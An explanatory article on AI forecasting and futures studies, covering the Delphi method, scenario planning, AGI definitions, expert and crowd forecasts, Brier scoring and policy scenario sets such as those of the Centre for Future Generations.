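# AI Forecasting, Futures Studies and Future-Sensitive Democracy

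## Two traditions of thinking about the future

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Futures studies is an older and broader field whose practitioners describe several possible futures and ask which of them people should want. A Californian study from the early 1960s is part of the history of both, but the two then grew apart, with different authors, methods and funders. Both are now relevant to decisions that democratic governments must make about AI. They are also relevant to the question of how far voters, parliaments and officials in a democracy can let reasoned expectations about the coming decades change what they decide today.

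A forecast is a claim about a future event or quantity that is precise enough to check, and it normally includes a probability. "There is a 30 per cent chance that unemployment among translators will exceed 20 per cent in 2032" is a forecast because anyone will be able to look up the figure. A scenario is a coherent account of how a future could come about. For example, cheap translation software spreads, agencies close, hospitals start to rely on the software, a mistranslated consent form causes a scandal, and legislators bring human translators back for some kinds of work. Nobody will be able to check that story in the same way, and its writer may not give it a probability.

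Foresight is the use of futures studies by governments and organisations to inform their decisions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* traces the word's popularity to H. G. Wells and notes that people still use it especially for governments' efforts to look ahead.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of this kind and lists seven others. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast date differed by 69 years depending on whether they were asked about high-level machine intelligence or the full automation of labour.

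### Futures studies after 1945

The American military paid for much of the first systematic work on the future. According to Futuribles, a Paris foresight centre, in the 1940s the US Air Force commissioned a study of technical advances with military uses and gave Douglas Aircraft the research project that became RAND. RAND says it developed its methods for studying the longer-range future, including the Delphi method and scenario analysis, in the late 1950s and 1960s.

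In the Delphi method, organisers send a group of experts the same questionnaire, asking how likely certain developments are and when to expect them. They send back a summary of the answers without names, let each expert revise their estimates after seeing what the others think, and then repeat the process. Because the experts never meet, a famous or forceful one is less likely to sway the others.

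*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made the method famous. The study drew on more than 100 experts, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*. The historian Jenny Andersson reports in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (2012) that the questions covered nuclear war, chemical control of ageing, mining on the moon, and computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence. The last of these questions, which AI forecasters now treat as their own, was thus already on a RAND questionnaire in 1964. Helmer hoped that such work would let people deal with political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

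That was a large claim for a procedure whose scientific basis, in Andersson's words, lay in "assembling and analyzing intuition". The RAND researchers treated convergence among the experts as a sign of accuracy, which it need not be. An expert who learns what the majority thinks may move towards it because the majority has better reasons or only because it is the majority, and the final round's answers would look the same in both cases.

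RAND's other method came from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. He wrote scenarios, which The Wilson Quarterly describes as plausible stories meant to make military planners reveal their assumptions and face the possible results of their decisions. A scenario could be useful without coming true. The technique moved into business from the late 1960s. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces this move through the archives. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose scenario work was led by Pierre Wack, did most to popularise the technique in the 1970s, and some writers still call the qualitative style of scenario planning the Shell approach.

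In France the field began with a philosopher rather than with strategists. Gaston Berger, who ran French higher education, revived the word *prospective* in a 1957 article. He thought society was changing so fast that it needed a way to see dangers in time to avoid them, and he wanted businessmen, intellectuals and policymakers to work on this together. After Berger died in 1960, the leading figure was Bertrand de Jouvenel, a political scientist who had moved in fascist circles between the wars and had since become a pro-American liberal. De Jouvenel feared that the state might outgrow its constitution. With money from the Ford Foundation, an American charity, he set up a project to publish essays on "the future of democratic institutions". He called the essays *futuribles*, from *futurs possibles*, or possible futures.

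De Jouvenel soon became more interested in how anyone can know about the future at all. He chose "art" over "science" for the title of his main book on the subject, *The Art of Conjecture*, because a person who conjectures is always choosing among several possible developments and ought to reflect on that choice. The foundation's staff complained that he had strayed from the plan, and did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967.

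By then an open quarrel had broken out. Robert Jungk, a West German journalist, attended a conference on prediction at Yale in the mid-1960s and came away thinking the American forecasters were cowboys, close to causing the clash they were predicting. He and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung later founded Mankind 2000. Its founders warned that knowledge of the future might become "the monopoly of power groups served by experts", and they reckoned that government departments, armed forces and large corporations had ordered and financed at least four fifths of the work. Andersson describes the disagreement as one between the future as an "is", whose traces a scientist can find, and the future as a "becoming", which people make by imagination and will. Both camps had reason to worry about control, since Soviet planners ran their own forecasting enterprise, *prognostik*, where it could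 be dangerous to believe that the future was open.

In the early 1970s, several governments found that they could make little use of the expertise they had paid for, and hopes of steering society by scientific prediction faded. The field survived in a more modest and academic form, with its own journals, degree programmes and a world federation. People in the field use the plural "futures" to show that more than one future is possible.

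They also commonly divide the subject into possible, probable and preferable futures, a division that makes most disputes in this area easier to follow. A possible future is one that could happen, and finding it takes imagination as well as knowledge. A probable future is one that is likely to happen, and judging it takes evidence about trends and causes. A preferable future is one that somebody judges worth aiming at. That judgment depends on values, so two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. RAND's Delphi panel mostly tried to identify probable futures. Kahn's scenarios and de Jouvenel's essays were about possible futures, and Jungk and Galtung wanted a public argument about preferable ones.

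### AI forecasting

AI forecasting has dealt almost entirely with probable futures. It began among computer scientists. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extended the trend in computing power to find the year in which ordinary machines would match it. The weak step in their argument is inferring equal intelligence from equal hardware. Looking back, Sarma and colleagues conclude that algorithms, data and training methods seem to matter independently of hardware.

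Simple extrapolation has worked well when the target was narrow. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recall that the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook (1995) plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would beat the world's best player in 1997. This was possible because chess has an agreed numerical rating that applies to both people and programs. The lack of such a rating for general intelligence is one reason forecasters resorted to asking people for their predictions.

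AI forecasters first surveyed AI researchers. Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in the early 1970s, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues count twelve major surveys between 2006 and the time they wrote. Later, forecasters asked crowds. Anyone can post a probability on the website Metaculus, which combines the answers and scores them once the outcome is known. This approach owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments showed that skilled generalists can match or beat subject experts on well-specified questions.

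A third line of work returned to computing trends with better data. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model compared the computation needed to train a highly capable AI system with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and posted the draft on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Research groups such as Epoch AI and METR now collect the measurements that such models depend on.

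In keeping with that history, Sarma and colleagues found most of the AI forecasting literature on organisations' blogs, forums and forecasting platforms, and little in indexed journals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already noticed that few broad studies of AI's progress had appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the leading academic journal for forecasting technology. That journal descends from one in which Western and Soviet futurists used to read each other's work. The AI forecasters had built their own institutions instead. This made them quick, since a forum post can respond to a new AI system within days. It also left the influential models with few independent checks, because single teams or individuals usually produced them and hardly anyone tried to reproduce the results.

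The forecasters acknowledge how hard the job is. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains in *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* that he is forecasting over decades, with no clearly relevant track record and no similar past forecasts to learn from, whereas election forecasters have both.

### Attempts to join the two

Between 2019 and 2020 Ross Gruetzemacher, then a doctoral student at Auburn University, tried with several co-authors to bring the two traditions together. Most surveys had asked for the date of a single event, the arrival of human-level AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) instead asked experts about five scenarios of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly whether or not it resembles a human mind. Some scenarios came close to AGI, while others resembled a collection of separate AI services. Experts gave the earliest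 dates for the less drastic scenarios and were least uncertain about them. With separate scenarios, an expert on narrow systems can say something useful about the nearer stages without having to imagine AI that improves itself or a state project on the scale of the atomic bomb.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) then sorted such changes into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

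| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity |
| Radically transformative | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open whether the levels would occur in order. A radical change could follow milder ones, which could serve as warnings, or it could come without them.

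In the 2021 revision of the same paper, they complained that many people had forecast the arrival of AGI and others had explored futures with very advanced AI, but few of these explorations had "used rigorous futures studies methods". They had in mind widely read books by Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Kurzweil, each written by one author thinking alone. They recommended Delphi studies and scenario planning because structured exercises bring in people who disagree with the author.

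Gruetzemacher's dissertation, also titled *Forecasting Transformative AI*, offers two new techniques for this purpose, both forms of what he calls scenario mapping. An ordinary scenario exercise produces a handful of stories, whereas a scenario map shows many possible future technologies as points in a network, with arrows from each to the ones it could lead to. Each route through the network is one path that AI development might take, and forecasters can add, remove or move points as news comes in. The larger framework also includes surveys, interviews, Delphi rounds and simple statistics. The approach is labour-intensive because it requires keeping a great many experts interested, which is hard even with a questionnaire.

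For their 2020 research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a Delphi study to decide what AI forecasters should work on. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 finished the second round, rating questions and methods from 1 to 5. The panel rated hybrid methods, which combine statistics with human judgement, most important, at 4.52. Scenario analysis scored 3.59, slightly below the average for all methods but well above forecasting tournaments at 2.99. The samples were small (only six people rated the hybrid methods), and the organisers had invited just two people for their experience with foresight techniques, so the panel consisted mostly of forecasters and economists rating methods from outside their fields. Even so, the panel thought it important to identify plausible paths to transformative AI, though it doubted that anyone could do this well.

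The complaint is somewhat weaker now. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024, and they recommend that governments use AGI forecasts much as defence planners use scenarios. Their report comes from RAND, where Gordon and Helmer once asked when computers would become the most significant form of intelligence. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers directed and checked their work.

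### Why democratic government enters the subject

Public choices about AI rest on assumptions about the future, whether or not anyone states them. A ministry that trains people for forty-year careers in accountancy is assuming that accountants will still have work. A parliament also makes assumptions when it approves power lines for data centres or puts off a law on AI safety until the next session. In a democracy, the people who live with the results are supposed to have some say in these choices, but they can hardly have it if they cannot see and question the assumptions. Mankind 2000's old worry about monopoly applies here with some force because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research belong to the companies that build it. Experts cannot settle the matter alone either, because which future is preferable is not a technical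 question. One way to involve citizens is the mini-public, a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and report. It works in a similar way to a jury, except that a mini-public on AI would have to judge things that have not happened yet and may never happen.

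## What an AI forecast claims and how it is checked

A forecast that anyone can check has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. People who quote forecasts usually leave out the rule, even though changing it can change the answer from yes to no.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, and forecasting questions about the next solution have used different rules for what counts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the views of a large panel of AI experts, covers whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" another problem. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result.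 A third rule comes from a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if the event happens. Under the terms in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, the Clay Institute must announce an award, and a disproof does not count.

In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) establishes that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. This settles the versions of the problem that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The result therefore appears to count as a yes under the expert panel's wording and counts as a no under the market's rule, while the Metaculus forecasters have to wait for journal publication.

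### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters of "AGI" may also be predicting different kinds of event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability and economists the social change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but having many users is not the same as raising productivity.

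The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the Millennium Prize forecast, makes forecasts about AI's capability, deployment and effect on society. Its organisers put questions every month to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Millennium Prize question is about capability. On deployment, the median expert forecast that AI would assist in 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the experts were asked. For social change, the organisers use a scale of technologies that runs from minor conveniences to the rise of humans. In spring 2026 the experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of ranking with electricity by 2040, and a 24 per cent chance of ranking one level higher, with agriculture.

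In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Part of that gap reflects the difference between machines being able to do a job and being used to do it. But Sarma and colleagues report that rewording the same definition can also change the forecast by 10 to 15 years, which is harder to justify.

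LEAP's definition of AGI is unusually exact. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert sees an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, is 2047.

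Someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80 per cent times 50 per cent, or 40 per cent, and would reach even odds only some years later, so it is wrong to summarise the answers as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

Defining the outcome by what the panel will agree on gives the organisers a way to settle a vague question, but it makes the forecast partly one about other people's opinions. For a question on "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the institute asked what share of the panel would choose that description, then mistakenly reported the answer, 23 per cent, as if it were the probability of rapid progress. Critics objected, and a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected the wording. The share and the probability can differ greatly, because a person who is sure that 23 per cent of colleagues will choose a description may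 think it has almost no chance of becoming the majority view.

### How forecasters arrive at a date

In an expert survey, the organisers ask many people for a date or a probability and report the median. This captures what people close to the research believe, but none of them has a track record on AGI, and people who choose to work in a field may be unusually hopeful about it. The medians can also change a lot from one survey to the next. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved 48 years closer.

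Crowd platforms and markets update faster, since people can change a forecast on the day a new AI system appears. Metaculus has been well calibrated on the questions it has been able to score. However, a question about AGI needs a rule precise enough to apply, and such a rule tends to describe something narrower and easier than AGI as most people imagine it, which pulls the forecast dates earlier. Markets are also less reliable for distant events because they tie up the bettor's money. Unless the market pays interest, a contract certain to pay a dollar in 20 years is worth only about 38 cents today if interest rates are 5 per cent, and that price would look like a 38 per cent probability. Few people trade in such markets, so a rich participant with a stake in AI companies could also move the price.

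Computing-based models, such as Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, start with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system. The modeller then projects how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. The forecast date is the first year in which developers could afford enough computation to train the system.

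The model's advantage is that critics can see every assumption. But estimates of the brain's computation, on which Cotra's first figure rests, differ by orders of magnitude. Developers have been increasing the computation in their largest training runs four- to sixfold a year. If Cotra's first figure is too low by a factor of 1,000, they would make up the difference in four or five years at that pace, but would need about 20 if growth slowed to 40 per cent a year. Errors in the two halves of the model therefore make each other worse. The model also retains the old weakness of inferring equal intelligence from equal hardware.

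Later modellers have tried to represent AI's own contribution to AI research. METR's *Notes* (2026) include a February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa that has only eight parameters and puts the automation of 99 per cent of AI research at about 2032. A model with fewer parameters is easier to criticise, but the value of each parameter is no more certain.

| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
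| Researchers: machines better at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Researchers: full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus: AGI, by an easier definition | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Cotra's computing model | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with trend data from 2025) |

The methods behind these revisions are less independent than they look, because survey respondents read Metaculus, Metaculus users read the computing models, and everybody reacts to the same product launches. The shared direction of the revisions is therefore weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues think, since they treat the methods as independent.

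### Extending a trend

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which means measuring something repeatedly, fitting a line, and extending it. The best-known measure for AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete on half of its attempts, given in the hours a human professional would need. METR first found that this length doubled about every seven months. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

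The choice between those two rates greatly affects the forecast. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading models, at nearly five hours. Three more doublings would bring that to a 40-hour working week. They would take 21 months at the older rate, ending in autumn 2027, or about ten and a half months at the newer one, ending in autumn 2026. The gap widens with every further doubling.

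Forecasters also have to choose what to measure. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, one of four measures showed no acceleration. On that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting developers had not focused on in recent training.

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers track "loss", roughly how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on OpenAI's own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

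Extending the steeper line gives very early dates, but the bend has a more ordinary possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated improvements at once. If that is right, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. Less than a year of data from one company is not enough to tell whether this explanation is correct. Similar figures from other developers would help, and Kaplan (2026) has now published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

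Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, an improvement that the loss alone would not show. Measuring capability directly is also getting more difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

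### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30 per cent chance, about 30 of them will occur. Forecasts need to be calibrated, but that is not enough to make them useful. Someone who knows that it rains on a third of days and forecasts a 33 per cent chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast does not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

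The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

Because the error is squared, forecasters score best, on average, by saying what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 per cent chance. Saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes q but says p adds (p − q)² to their expected score.

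### Scoring the Millennium Prize forecasts

LEAP's organisers asked 277 experts the Millennium Prize question in August and September 2025. The median answers were 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 81 per cent or more and a quarter said 30 per cent or less.

The Navier–Stokes proof came a year later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion. The Riemann proof fits the words "substantially assist", and the Navier–Stokes proof fits "solve". If the organisers agree, the question resolves as yes for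 all three dates.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if yes |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Median expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile, by 2040 | 81% | 0.04 |
| Lower quartile, by 2040 | 30% | 0.49 |

The median expert looks respectable on the 2040 forecast but poor on the 2027 one. The nearer dates are more informative here because the experts' mistake was mostly about speed.

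The resolution rule could still change some of these numbers. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and many of the experts with low forecasts argued that this made a yes for 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. If a yes required the prize to be awarded, the 2027 forecast would resolve as no, and the median expert's score on it would improve from 0.81 to 0.01.

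Experts with high forecasts often cited the chief executive of Google DeepMind in their written reasons. He had said in January 2025 that the company, working with mathematicians, was about 12 to 18 months away from solving a prize problem, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes. Experts with low forecasts generally ignored or dismissed such statements by companies. They pointed out that mathematicians had solved one prize problem in 25 years, and some thought that the current kind of AI could not do creative mathematics. Navier–Stokes was solved very close to the date the executive had given, but by OpenAI. This surprised OpenAI's own staff, who had set their system to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September. One of them, Noam Brown, said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

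One outcome cannot show that the experts who said 81 per cent are well calibrated, or that those who said 30 per cent are not. Events with a 30 per cent chance often happen. The outcome was 2.7 times as likely under the higher forecast as under the lower one (0.81/0.30), which is a reason to shift some trust towards the first group but not to dismiss the second. Even 20 separate forecasts of 30 per cent would be a weak test, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect six of the events to happen and could easily see four or eight. Asking 277 people the same question does not make the test stronger, because there is still only one outcome.

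Scoring such a question early also introduces a bias. A forecast that something will happen by 2040 can resolve as yes in 2026, but as no only in 2040. Scoring long-range AI forecasts as soon as they resolve therefore skews the early results toward yes, which may make people who expected fast progress look more accurate than they are.

### How forecasters did on 2025 and 2026

Forecasts over a single year avoid that problem because they can all be checked at the same time. Late in 2024, the AI Digest began collecting forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI describes the participants as mostly junior, worried about catastrophe, and expecting AI to advance quickly.

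| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
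| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, considering how much most of the scores changed. The forecasters did worse at predicting effects in the world. They expected about half the companies' actual revenue, partly because the baseline they saw was months out of date. Even with the right baseline, the two- to threefold annual growth many of them assumed would have given $19 billion at most. They also expected more than three times as much public concern as there was, which is a reason for caution when people who follow AI closely predict how voters will react to it.

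They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The medians were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomous behaviour and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of those medians is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50 per cent each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

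The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, provides a longer record. It makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them itself. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. The misses are still informative, because many got the direction right but the timing wrong. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model within a year. Nobody did by the deadline, but developers passed that mark later. The forecast could have helped a ministry plan power stations, though an investor who bet on the date would have lost money.

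AI progress can also come close to a year-end forecast within a few weeks. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the length of task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

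### Forecasts made decades ahead

There is much less evidence about forecasts over decades. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old AI predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were writing. This pattern is suspicious because an event 20 years off is close enough to justify attention and funding, but far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to be held to account if it doesn't happen. However, the set of predictions was small, and recent forecasts, whatever their other faults, do not fit the pattern. Metaculus users placed AGI about 50 years ahead in 2020 and about seven years ahead by early 2026.

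The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion could bring long-range forecasts closer together. Superforecasters and subject experts estimated threats to humanity's survival and argued about them for months. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI at the end, and infer that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to transformative events decades away. The disagreement does not prove this, since one group may have been right all along, but it shows that good forecasting records and long discussion were not enough to settle the question.

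In the 2025 survey, accuracy on nearer events gave little reason to trust one side over the other. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate about the coming year, and the second group's small advantage was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to machines that can do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting intermediate milestones, which would give people with different long-range views predictions that can be checked before 2040.

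## What a scenario is and what kinds there are

A scenario describes a starting point, a sequence of events and the causes that connect them. A forecast such as "a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050" gives a minister a probability but doesn't describe the years in between. "AI does most clerical work by 2035" is only an end state. It becomes a scenario when somebody explains which employers bought the software, why the courts and unions did not stop them, and what happened to the clerks.

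Futures researchers commonly sort scenarios by the question the writer wants to answer. A predictive scenario describes what the writer thinks will happen. An exploratory scenario describes what could happen. Exploratory scenarios nearly always come in sets, because a single possible future doesn't show the range. A normative scenario starts from a goal the writer has chosen and describes how people could reach it. These three kinds roughly match the division into probable, possible and preferable futures.

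A scenario's kind is not always obvious from the text, but it determines which objections count. Being unlikely is a serious objection to a prediction but a weak one to an exploratory scenario, whose writer claimed only that the events could happen. A normative scenario may be unlikely because nobody has yet decided to pursue its goal.

### Building a small exploratory set

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes scenario planning as a group of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. Scenario planning therefore starts with a decision, such as whether a labour ministry should commit ten years of funding to two-year retraining courses for office workers.

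The planners next list the forces that could affect the result, such as the growth of AI's capabilities, how fast employers adopt AI, employment law, wages, and the ageing of the workforce. They then look for forces that are both important and uncertain. Ageing is important but fairly predictable, since the people who will be 60 in 2036 are already 50, so it is the same in every story. Capability growth and adoption are both important and uncertain. If each can be slow or fast, their combinations give the planners four futures to write.

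| Capability growth | Adoption | The country in 2036 | How the courses do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Most offices work much as they did in 2026 | Many students retrain needlessly, since their old jobs survive |
| Slow | Fast | Employers use modest AI everywhere, and routine clerical jobs shrink steadily | Well, because the skills employers want stay stable long enough to teach |
| Fast | Slow | AI can do most office work, but liability law and old computer systems keep it out | Few people enrol, and one change in the law could then remove a great many jobs at once |
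| Fast | Fast | AI takes over one occupation after another within months | Badly, because AI can do many of the new jobs before the students graduate |

In a real exercise, each row would be several pages long, with events in order and people reacting to them. Even the short version shows that the plan works well in only one of the four futures, the one where AI spreads quickly but does not improve much. The ministry could respond by shortening the courses, reviewing the funding every two years, and adding insurance for people who lose their jobs. The insurance would cost little in the futures where few jobs disappear and would help most in those where the courses fail.

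A grid like this reduces two continuous quantities to two values each. Its axes are unlikely to be independent, because employers adopt a capable and reliable system more readily than a poor one, so some rows are more plausible than others. The grid also leaves out who controls the AI, whether criminals misuse it, and whether there is a war over Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made. Each new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of futures, so a planner who adds more factors soon has too many to write.

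### Five scenarios from 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, faced that problem when it built an exploratory set for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers began with 25 factors that could change an important decision about AI and kept nine that they judged reasonably independent of one another. These included whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone has a dependable way to align very capable AI with its developer's goals, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to restrict its development. They rejected rapid uptake of AI as a core factor because they thought it depended largely on the others. By that standard, the ministry's second axis was a poor choice, though a ministry concerned with jobs might reasonably keep it.

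Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Morphological analysis means examining large numbers of such combinations and discarding the ones that make no sense. The researchers worked through pairs and triplets of factors and threw out combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They dropped every future with an escalating US–China AI race but no automated AI research, because they thought governments would not race without the prospect of rapid gains. They also dropped futures in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else, the American lead over China is under a year, and there is no international agreement.

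The researchers excluded some futures for reasons other than plausibility. For example, they left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not misused on a large scale. They thought these futures were less useful to policymakers, not that they were unlikely. This is a defensible choice for a planning exercise, but it means that readers cannot infer how likely trouble is from the number of scenarios that go badly.

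The method also involves more judgement than it appears to. Strictly applying the four exclusion rules the researchers describe would still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. They reduced these to ten storylines by grouping similar futures and deciding which ones they had to include. Twenty experts from outside industry then criticised the drafts. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers expected a long standoff, so the final version includes both endings.

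*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, consists of five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. One ending is a calm period of cheap, useful tools. In the other, hackers remove the safeguards from an open model and attack poorly protected businesses. The remaining scenarios cover dominance by a few companies, diplomacy after an AI disaster, an arms race, and a runaway acceleration of AI research. The centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to consider each future in its own right.

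The UK government has a similar set. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties into five narratives. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as ranging from slow progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI. The narratives leave out any action by the British government so that officials can use them to compare what happens with and without a policy.

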